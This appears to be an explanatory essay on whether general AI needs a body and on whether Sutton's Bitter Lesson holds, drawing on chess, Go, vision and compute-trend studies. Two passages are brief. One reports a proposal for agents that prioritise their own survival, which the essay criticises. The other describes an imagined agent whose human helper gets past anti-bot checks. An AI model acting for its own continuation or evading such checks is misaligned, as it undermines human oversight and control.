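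*A call for embodied AI* (2024), a position paper that presents embodiment as the next fundamental step towards AGI, cites a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein placed two kittens in a carousel. One could move itself and the other could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. The experiment supports the importance of learning through action, which does not necessarily require a physical body. A software agent exploring a virtual building also chooses what it will see next.

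### Symbols and what they stand for

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese would go from symbols to more symbols without ever learning what they refer to. Harnad argued that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and that any meaning its symbols have is "parasitic" on the people who interpret them. People connect words to things through their senses and movement, so a machine might need a body to do the same.

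Harnad applied the argument to language models in 2024, according to *What General Intelligence Requires*. A model trained on text learns that "fire" often appears near "heat" and "smoke", but it has never encountered a fire. He thinks adding pictures does not help, because the model receives them as encoded data too, so it only exchanges a Chinese–Chinese dictionary for a Chinese–image one.

Some philosophers reply that text alone can ground words. Ma and Narayanan, who take no side on this, cite Mollo and Millière's argument that the internal states of a text-only model could correspond, consistently and causally, to things in the world. The people who wrote the text would provide the link. What they write about fire depends partly on what fire does, so a model that captures the patterns in their writing may also capture something about fire.

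Another reply is that symbols need grounding, but a body is not the only way to provide it. A thermometer connected to a program links the word "hot" to temperature, and few people would call the two together a body. Harnad's objection to pictures may also be too broad. If encoding breaks the link between symbol and thing, human eyes could not ground words either, because they also send the brain encoded signals. If grounding requires acting on the things one sees, a machine needs interaction, which may or may not require a physical body.

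If AGI is defined by performance, a lack of grounding matters only if it leads to failures. *What General Intelligence Requires* argues that ungrounded systems fail systematically when a task requires reference to the actual state of the world. A language model with no other source of information can't determine whether someone's stove is on, but a camera would solve that particular problem.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) make a similar argument about knowledge in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*. They say that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately relies on people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm. That is true, but the person explaining need not have eaten any. Most people who know that certain mushrooms are deadly have never tried one, just as blind people learn the colours of fruit from those who can see. The banana example shows that somebody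 must have had the experience, and that others can then learn about it through words.

### Motivation and staying alive

Another argument concerns why an intelligent system would do anything at all. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. The neurologist Antonio Damasio holds that rational thought grew out of this process and still relies on it, because signals from the body mark some options as good and others as bad. He cites patients who have lost these signals and make poor decisions even though their logical reasoning is intact. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, whose work inspired enactivism, went further and described living itself as a process of cognition. If they are right, a machine that does not have to maintain itself to survive has no basis for preferring one outcome to another.

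Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment. They think survival requires intelligence because it is difficult, so a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could require it too. Programs that learn to play chess and Go partly support this view, since they pursue a goal at a superhuman level without having to stay alive.

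A Go program can win even if, as an enactivist could object, its goal belongs to its designers and it does not care whether it loses. This may still be an important difference between machines and animals. Ma and Narayanan regard feeling, consciousness and the ability to set one's own goals as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence as such. Damasio's patients show that people need some way of valuing options besides logic, but not that a machine's way of doing so must come from a body.

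*A call for embodied AI* applies the argument about motivation to language models and concludes that they tend to make things up because they cannot care about the truth. It proposes building agents that prioritize their own continued existence and their ties to people, and so learn the value of truth.

One of the paper's own examples casts doubt on this. The paper describes the systems that recommend content on social media as closer to embodiment than language models are, because they learn from interacting with people and have goals linked to their own survival. But it also says these systems can encourage addiction and spread harmful content. Pressure to survive favours whatever content keeps a system in use, whether or not it is true.

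### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan set out the case against necessity step by step. By embodiment they mean spatial presence in the physical world. An agent is anything that continuously senses and acts in an environment, which may be digital. They then take five established definitions of intelligence. One of these measures the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, for example, and another how efficiently a learner turns experience into new skills. They argue that an agent with four properties would satisfy all five:

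- **Motivation.** The agent must distinguish its current state from a desired one. Symbols by themselves are neither good nor bad, so the agent has to get their value from the things they refer to. Those things can be in a digital environment.
- **Prediction.** This does not even need grounding. Language models predict text very well from its statistical patterns.
- **An understanding of causes.** The agent must change something and observe the result. It needs an environment with consistent rules, but not a physical one. Language models that use software tools already get feedback of this kind.
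- **Learning from experience.** The agent needs a way to tell better states from worse, which again requires grounding, and a method for reaching the better ones. Learning by trial and error has worked for chess and Go without any physical environment.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence does not require a body, since none of the four does. They conclude that it does require grounding, because prediction alone would not satisfy any of the five definitions.

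They imagine a language model that browses the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time, perhaps by selling code fixes or small programs. A cooperative human sets the goal, transfers money and gets past checks designed to keep bots out, but contributes no ideas. The example is plausible, though the agent still relies on a person for online steps that require one.

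Most of the argument's weak points come from its definitions. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other readings of their terms could lead to other conclusions, and they do not say how much of each property an agent needs. A program that learns Go has a goal, predicts its opponent's moves, observes the effects of its own moves and improves with experience, yet it can only play Go. General intelligence would require the four properties across a very wide range of tasks. Showing that each property is possible in some digital environment does not show that a system without a body could have all four across that range.

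An agent also has to acquire grounding concept by concept. One that deletes files learns what "file" and "delete" refer to, but nothing about "heavy" or "fire". Ma and Narayanan can accept this because they treat intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that operates only online doesn't need physical intuition. Most definitions of AGI require more. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out physical skills, include questions such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete.

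Ma and Narayanan think a system could learn physical intuition without a body, and mention models that have learned concepts such as gravity from visual input alone. But they concede that learning this way is extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way" to gain that intuition.

They make a similar concession about the objection that digital environments carry too little information. They reply that, in theory, a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal exactly from samples taken at twice the signal's highest frequency, and that human senses have limited resolution anyway. But they expect AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because it is so hard to build a simulated environment that is both complex and consistent. Someone who accepted their whole argument could therefore still decide that the best way to build an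 AGI is to give it a body.

### How much of a body?

Richard Ngo complains that embodied cognition is a slippery concept, and the arguments for necessity support him. *A call for embodied AI* counts anything that perceives, influences and learns from its environment as embodied, such as a router that learns to manage traffic in a telecommunications network. It even predicts that future language models serving as personal assistants will be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". By this standard, Ma and Narayanan's internet agent has a body, so the apparent contradiction between the two papers is largely a disagreement about what "embodied" means.

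If any loop of sensing and acting counts as a body, an AGI plausibly needs one, because an agent that cannot intervene in anything will have trouble testing its ideas about causes. But this is a very weak requirement, which software agents already meet.

A simulated body is a more definite requirement. *NeuroAI and Beyond* explicitly allows for simulated systems, but says that an embodied agent should have a shape with physical constraints, interact with the physics of its world and keep its identity over time. An internet agent would fail at least the first of these conditions. Tan and Jaiswal also accept virtual environments in their definition of embodiment. If a simulated body is enough, an AGI could develop entirely inside a computer, provided the simulation is good enough. That is a demanding condition, because agents that do well in simulators often fail in the real world. *A call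 for embodied AI* described this problem as unresolved in 2024.

None of these arguments supports the need for a human-like body. Octopuses also have to stay alive, act on their surroundings and connect what they sense to what is there. *NeuroAI and Beyond* proposes learning from the variety of bodies that evolved in air, in water and on land. The best argument for a human-like body is the theory that people build abstract concepts from physical experiences such as grasping. If the theory is right, a machine with a different body might form different concepts and find people harder to understand. But that would not prevent it from being generally intelligent.

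Under this theory, even a human-like body might not be enough if the machine acquired it late. *What General Intelligence Requires* points out that robots built on language models get most of their concepts from text and images on the internet, and only then learn to move. Children start moving before they acquire most of their concepts. If bodily experience has to come first, adding a body to a trained language model would come too late.

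### How much depends on the definition of AGI

Some definitions of AGI settle part of the question. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) reviews nine definitions and recommends judging a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. By that standard, an AGI would have to think as people do only if nothing else could produce human-level results.

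Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must perform physical tasks. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) defines embodied AGI as a separate goal with five levels and places the field between the first and second. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asks about a system that can both do physical work and pass a demanding conversation test.

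| Definition | Physical tasks | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out | No body |
| Morris and colleagues | Add to generality but are not required | No body |
| Burnell and colleagues | Motor control is one of many abilities | Unclear |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most economically valuable work" | Depends on which work counts |
| Gary Marcus's five tasks | Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | A robot that can cook |
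| Barnett | Assembling a detailed model car | Robot hands or something similar |
| Wang and Sun | Open-ended tasks in the real world | A robot, with humanoid behaviour at the highest level |

Hendrycks and colleagues left physical tasks out of their scoring, so OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 lost no points for having no limbs. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's largest gap was in storing new long-term memories, where it scored zero.

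Hendrycks and colleagues separate mental from physical skills differently from the theory of human abilities on which they base their test. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an influential version of that theory lists 16 broad cognitive abilities, including touch, the sense of one's own movement and the control of movement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which examines the assumptions behind talk of AGI, argues that ranking mental tasks above physical ones is a value judgement, and that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests.

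Other definitions are ambiguous about whether an AGI needs a body. Burnell and colleagues divide intelligence into ten faculties, and say that a system that lags behind people in any of them lacks the generality of human intelligence. They place motor control in the same faculty as speech and text, and don't say how to combine the scores, so a system without limbs might score much lower or only slightly lower.

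The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter seems to include physical jobs, since many of them are economically valuable. But Morris and colleagues note that the company closed its robotics division in 2021, and infer that it probably did not mean to include them. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence discussed a claim that the language model Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition, which the newsletter's editor, Ajeya Cotra, rejected. The newsletter treats that definition as similar to Wikipedia's, which covers "virtually all cognitive tasks". But if OpenAI's definition does include physical jobs, a system that could do any office job but could not repair a pipe would meet only Wikipedia's.

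Tan and Jaiswal defend including physical tasks in AGI. They answer the objection that controlling movement is robotics, not intelligence, by arguing that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language, leaving only abstract reasoning. They add that even abstract planning depends on physical facts, such as whether a floor can bear a robot's weight. Their first point is a fair warning against limiting AGI to what current systems do well. A planner does need information about floors and robots, but it could get that information from measurements.

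They also argue that, because no agreed test for AGI exists, only a robot that copes with uncontrolled real-world situations over a long period will convince most discerning researchers that it is an AGI. But a system may be an AGI without meeting that standard.

Barnett's question requires a system to control a robot, but not to have learned through one. According to the criteria reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the system must assemble the equivalent of a 1:8 scale Ferrari from human-readable instructions "when equipped with appropriate actuators". A model that had learned only from text, video and simulation could pass if it could control the robot hands it was given. In October 2025, forecasters expected a system that met Barnett's criteria in October 2033. They expected a weaker form of general AI, for which Metaculus requires no robotics, in August 2027. Robotics explains only part of the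 six-year gap, because Barnett's question also includes a harder conversation test.

A system could also need a body during training to pass a test that involves no physical tasks. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks for AGI, but they accept that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some mental tasks depend on.

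## What is the Bitter Lesson, and does the record support it?

The LessWrong reviewer's reply to Mitchell relies on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay Rich Sutton posted in March 2019. Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton bases the lesson on four observations about AI research:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
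2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton attributes the pattern to an exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation. This trend is broader than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Most researchers work as if their compute were fixed, in which case adding knowledge to a system is almost the only way to improve it. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and a method that cannot use it falls behind.

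Sutton singles out search and learning because they seem to keep improving however much compute researchers add. A faster computer lets a search program examine more possibilities and a learning program practise more or study more examples, but it does not improve a rule such as "keep your king safe". Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle build in knowledge and also use more compute. But he thinks that in practice the two compete for researchers' time, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

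Sutton also makes a stronger claim about minds in the essay. He thinks their contents are endlessly complex, so designers should stop looking for simple ways to represent things like space and objects. They should build in only methods that let a system discover these things for itself. This claim conflicts most with the view of Mitchell, who wants a scientific understanding of intelligence first.

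### A worked example

The better method can look worse for a long time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hand-coded system scores 60 + 2x on a test and a general learning system scores 20 + 12x, where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute since the start. The scores are equal when 60 + 2x = 20 + 12x, which gives x = 4. If compute grows tenfold every five years, the learning system takes 20 years to catch up.

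| Years | Compute (start = 1) | Hand-coded system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 44 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 66 | 56 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 68 | 68 |
| 25 | 100,000 | 70 | 80 |

The hand-coded system scores higher for the first 15 years, so it is the better choice for a three-year project in that period. The general system later overtakes it because its score rises faster with compute, which a comparison at a single point in time would not show.

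The date of the crossover depends heavily on how fast compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain from Moore's law at about 32-fold in ten years, which would delay the crossover to about year 27. The paper also cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, because developers have spent more as well as bought better chips. At that rate, the crossover would come after six and a half years. If compute stopped growing after a thousandfold increase, the hand-coded system would always stay ahead.

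The example also assumes that both lines stay straight. A learning system that runs out of useful data might stop improving at 50, and then no amount of compute would let it catch up.

### Chess

In Sutton's first case, IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton attributes the win to "massive, deep search" and says that researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess were dismayed.

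Deep Blue searched on a huge scale, but it also contained a great deal of human knowledge. Its builders report in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) that it used 480 special chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. To judge a position, it used over 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. An earlier version with about 6,400 features and fewer than half as many chips had lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team then decided that the search was good enough, and spent most of the time before the rematch on the features. Some of the new features corrected specific weaknesses the team had noticed in the lost match or in practice games against a grandmaster.

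In his notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He quotes its builders on a rule for a rook standing behind a pawn that may be able to capture an enemy pawn. The rule gives the rook about half the credit it would get if nothing blocked its path, and it mattered a great deal in the second game of the match. Deep Blue's victory is good evidence that search works, but it gives little reason to think that expert knowledge doesn't help.

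AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is a much better example for Sutton. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned from the rules and self-play, without human games. For each position, a neural network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to explore the most promising lines of play. The program plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to match the moves the search favored and the result of the game. The improved network then makes later searches better, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

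After nine hours of training on 44 million practice games, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program whose features and search rules people had refined over many years. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so it did not win by searching more. Most of its computation had gone into training, when 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips generated the practice games. The two programs played on different kinds of hardware, so the match does not show which would win with equal computing power.

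AlphaZero still contained some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules, matched its network to the grid of the board, and set the amount of random exploration according to the typical number of legal moves. None of this is knowledge of how to play well, which is the kind Sutton's lesson is about.

Chess engines since then have combined the two approaches. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and they later removed the handcrafted evaluation features. They kept the engine's traditional search, which still uses many rules that people worked out for chess.

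### Go

Researchers never had a good hand-coded system to beat in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that game-specific methods worked well for chess and its Japanese relative shogi, but that nobody found successful rules of thumb for judging positions in Go. Go programs therefore had to learn to judge them.

Later DeepMind programs tested Sutton's idea by removing human knowledge step by step:

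- AlphaGo, which beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from the games of human experts.
- AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo 100–0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).
- AlphaZero no longer used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images. It won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training.
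- MuZero did not receive the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had it learn its own model of how each game works. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go.

The designers also changed the training methods and hardware between versions, so these results do not measure exactly how much each piece of knowledge contributed. But they show that programs could do without it. In Go, human games may have limited AlphaGo's play, as Sutton's third observation suggests. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them, also used fewer chips to play. Scientific American reported that it ran on four TPUs, while AlphaGo used 48 against Lee Sedol.

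MuZero also learned 57 Atari video games and set a record for the average score across them. Its best results required 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. That much experience is easy to generate in a simulated game but usually not in the physical world.

### Speech and vision

Sutton's account of speech recognition begins with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models, which needed more computation and, he writes, won out. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate all work on language, and neural networks later took this change further. The overall shift is not in doubt, but Sutton gives no figures, so this case is hard to compare with the others.

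The Bitter Lesson is easier to check in computer vision, where researchers used to design the features by which a program recognised objects, such as edges or distinctive small patches. In 2012 researchers entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs with up to five guesses each. According to *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024), all five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than that of earlier programs. In his lecture slides *Engineering AI vs. Science AI* (2023), the vision researcher Efros estimates that the change made 80% of the field's earlier papers obsolete.

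AlexNet's design included some human insight, as Sutton acknowledges. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, so it can recognise a cat in a corner as easily as one in the middle. Reusing filters in this way is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a learning system's design that favours some solutions before training.

Researchers have since tested whether networks need this bias. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer assumes much less than a convolutional network about how the parts of an image relate to each other. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when trained on about 300 million. This is the crossover from the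 worked example, except that it depends on data as well as compute.

The amount of data a general method needs also varies with the kind of data. A vision laboratory at Brown University (2026) agrees that the Bitter Lesson has held in its field, but notes that systems for generating three-dimensional objects have learned from fewer than a million examples, far fewer than systems for flat images have used. The laboratory says this observation still needs proper measurement.

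### Cases that fit less well

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It combined learning with expert knowledge. It learned from well over 100,000 known structures, but its designers also built in facts about three-dimensional geometry and had it compare each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that change together as proteins evolve often touch. AlphaFold 3 dropped some of the built-in geometry in 2024, as Sutton would predict, but it still used the evolutionary comparison.

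Nielsen gives a similar example from particle physics, where standard neural networks are almost hopeless at certain calculations unless their designers build in the symmetries of the problem. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the Bitter Lesson applies more in fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This would explain much of the record. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph look like a cat, but physicists can state a symmetry in one line, and it is exactly true. Learning such a fact from data has no advantage over building it in, except perhaps a simpler design.

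Nielsen also objects to Sutton's choice of cases. People program operating systems and pocket calculators by hand, and in factoring large numbers, mathematical insight has brought far more progress than faster chips. Dismissing these examples as not AI problems risks defining AI as whatever people cannot program by hand. Since Nielsen wrote, AI systems have learned to write a great deal of software, but that software is still ordinary code rather than a neural network that does the calculator's job.

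He also complains that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately" without saying when. If a hybrid is ahead today, a defender of the lesson can always reply that it is too early to tell. Nielsen guesses that a program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, IBM's engineers were right to add thousands of features, even though such features later became unnecessary.

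### Brooks's reply

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*. He made six objections, some of which have held up better than others since 2019.

Brooks's first example was convolution, which people designed. He thought that making a network learn the same thing from data would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. The image transformer has since worked without convolution, but it needed roughly 200 times as many images to outperform convolutional networks, so he was right that the human insight had saved a great deal of training.

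He also objected that large datasets hide human work. He mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting. If engineers fix the problem by collecting and labelling more pictures, they are still putting in their own knowledge, but through the data.

This objection has grown stronger. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models. But choosing examples is different from writing rules. Someone who labels a photograph "stop sign" doesn't need to know how people recognise red, and most of the text that language models learn from already existed. Brooks is right that people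 supply the knowledge, but they no longer have to understand it well enough to program it.

Brooks also pointed out that people design the network and the training procedure. They still do, but their designs are now less specific to one subject. The transformer began as a system for translation and now handles text, images and sound. Designing it took human ingenuity, as Brooks says, but its designers drew on their understanding of how networks learn. They did not need a theory of grammar or sight, which is the kind of knowledge Sutton warned against building in.

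Brooks also objected that people need only a few examples where machines need millions, and that only very large companies could pay for so much training. His point about examples is still plausible. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI systems have become much better at learning from little data, and thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. The evidence on cost is mixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen five- to tenfold a year, but the most advanced models have become more expensive to develop. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year.

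Brooks's fifth objection was that chips are improving more slowly. Some computer architects had told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year towards twenty. He added that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. Compute has kept growing despite the slowdown, and Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. But Sutton's explanation relies on each unit of computation getting cheaper, which lets compute grow even on a fixed budget. Part of the recent growth comes instead from buying more chips, which can't continue once investors' money or electricity runs out.

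Finally, Brooks feared that engineers would save power by designing chips around particular networks, and would then need new hardware for every new problem. This has mostly not happened. Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, whereas AlphaZero used the same TPUs for three games, and AI chips today run networks for many purposes.

Brooks concluded that people should compare everything each approach requires, including human effort, money and energy. That is sensible advice for choosing a method now, but it does not refute Sutton's claim about which methods win after compute has become much cheaper. The two disagree most about what counts as human knowledge. No AI system has succeeded without human knowledge if the term includes every choice of data and network. But Sutton's examples suggest that he means knowledge of the subject that designers write into the program, and systems for games,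 speech and vision have needed less and less of that.

### Attempts to measure the lesson

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* looked for the pattern in computer-vision research from 2005 to 2024. It took about 200 papers a year from a leading conference and had three language models score each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five qualities, including a preference for learning over engineering and a preference for methods that improve with more compute. Scores on those two rose over the period, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but scores for search did not.

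Papers that scored higher also tended to receive more citations, but the link was weak. The five scores together accounted for between about 3% and 31% of the variation in citations, depending on the year. No human experts checked the ratings. More fundamentally, the study measures what researchers chose to work on and cite, which need not be what worked best. It shows that the field adopted Sutton's advice, but not whether the advice was good.

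Studies of language models come closer to testing the lesson itself, because they estimate how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods. Researchers measure an improvement in method by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. If the old method needs C FLOPs and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f, so a gain of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute.

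In 2024 Epoch AI published *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used data on 231 models to estimate how much progress came from better methods and how much from more compute. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of about 22,000 times from better methods between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about ten million times, or seven orders of magnitude. By this count, compute supplied seven of the roughly eleven orders of magnitude of progress, and better methods the other four.

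To find the source of the gain from methods, Gundlach and colleagues then trained small language models, removed recent improvements one at a time and measured the effect. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute, and together they gave a less than 10-fold gain. The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher level. The trend implies a 352-fold gain if extended to the training budgets of 2023.

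They estimate a total gain of about 3,360 by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training data. Both changes matter more as compute grows. With a small budget of 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain might be only about 20. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from a few ideas that became more useful as compute budgets grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* sets out this interpretation.

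If this is right, it supports a modified version of Sutton's argument. The transformer resembles the general system in the worked example, because its advantage lies mainly in how quickly it improves with compute. It would have looked like a modest invention without that compute. But people had to invent it, and the same compute would have achieved much less without it.

The numbers are much less certain than they look. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with at most 29 million adjustable weights, and reached the 2023 figures by extending their trends across several orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily. Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold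 a year, but would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an ability a leading model already has falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

Better data may have mattered more than better networks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of seven network designs and seven public text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, the newest text gave a gain of 12 over the oldest, while the newest design gave a gain of 3.7. They warn that their models are tiny by current standards, and that designs have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

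Their result quantifies Brooks's point about data. Part of the gain came from people choosing what to train a model on. However, some recent collections use a trained classifier to select useful pages, so machine learning has begun to replace human judgment there too.

### A regularity with conditions

The Bitter Lesson is a fairly good generalisation from history. In games and vision, general methods overtook hand-coded systems by wide margins, and later systems did better with even less built-in knowledge. But Sutton derives it from a few cases he chose himself, and offers no theory of when general methods must overtake hand-coded systems, or whether they must. Nielsen treats it as a rule of thumb to keep in mind while looking at the evidence in each field. The cases suggest that it holds under three conditions.

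The Bitter Lesson depends on compute continuing to grow and get cheaper, as does the LessWrong reviewer's confidence that a factor of 100 hardly matters. Some prominent researchers already expect scale to matter less than it did. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

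General methods that rely on compute need enough data, or a practical way to produce it. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, and language models could train on text from the internet. The image transformer performed worse than convolutional networks until it was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. No comparable store of recorded experience exists for robots, so this condition is much harder to meet for physical skills.

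The system also needs a usable training signal, which is a measure of whether it is doing better or worse. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and an Atari game keeps score. In language model training, each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. Extra compute helps less when success is slow to appear or people disagree about what it is, because the system then can't identify which attempts to learn from.

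## Does the Bitter Lesson count against giving AI a body?

The LessWrong reviewer uses the Bitter Lesson to set aside Mitchell's call for more research on embodied cognition. This argument works only if applying the findings of that research means writing human knowledge into a program.

A designer who took embodied cognition seriously could do at least four things, and they don't all involve building in knowledge.

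| What the designer does | Example | Does Sutton's argument count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes body-based concepts into the program | Rules for "support" or "balance" | Yes |
| Builds in an inductive bias | A network that divides every scene into lasting objects | Partly |
| Gives the system sensors and the power to act | A camera and a gripper | No |
| Copies the human form | Two legs and five-fingered hands | Only if the sole reason is that people have it |

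### Writing body-based concepts by hand

If people understand the "support" for an argument through their experience of physical support, a designer could write down the rules of physical support and have a program apply them to arguments. Sutton warns against this kind of project, in which people would have to write more rules for every new concept.

Mitchell doesn't recommend hand-coding human knowledge either. The expert systems of the 1980s used rules written by human experts, and Mitchell explains that they coped badly with new situations because the experts relied on common sense they weren't aware of and so never wrote down. If much of human thought depends on bodily skill, the problem is even worse, because few people can describe how they keep their balance. Embodied cognition therefore gives designers another reason to avoid hand-coding, as Sutton advises.

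### Building in an infant's core knowledge

Mitchell and Sutton disagree more about what a system should know at the start. In her conclusion, Mitchell writes that machines will need the "core", perhaps innate, knowledge that infants have about space, time, causality, objects and other living agents. Sutton lists several of these among the things not to build in.

Mitchell and Sutton may disagree less than this suggests. Mitchell says machines must have this knowledge, but she doesn't say programmers must write it. She recommends studying how young children develop, and quotes Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's. Such a program would still have to learn most things, and Sutton also wants agents that "can discover like we can".

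In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast with Sutton and a former student who co-founded a company with him, Sutton says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it should work together with learning. He complains that researchers fond of human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. This is a warning about how researchers behave and doesn't show that a built-in idea of an object would hold a system back.

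Such a bias is most useful when data is scarce, as it is for robots. A bias that a system can unlearn with enough data is also less risky than a fixed rule.

But core knowledge is not a strong argument for a body. If infants are born with it, they don't acquire it by using their bodies, and a machine could in principle start with it too.

### Giving a system sensors and the power to act

Sutton's argument against built-in knowledge does not apply to sensors and motors, because they give a learner more data without building in any knowledge of what the data means. A camera, for example, supplies images, but the system still has to learn what a chair looks like.

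In robotics, the case for bodies began partly as a case against built-in knowledge. Traditional AI researchers expected a robot to keep an objective model of its surroundings, with a separate entry for each object. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described mobile robots that worked without such a model. Each robot ran several simple activities in parallel, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, all connected directly to its sensors and motors. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks named embodiment and situatedness as two cornerstones of the approach. Situatedness means dealing with the world directly instead of through abstract descriptions.

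He did not ban internal models altogether. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later clarification that a robot could have "partial models of the world". Engineers also wrote most of the robots' activities by hand. Sutton's argument counts against this hand-coding, but not against giving the robots wheels and sensors.

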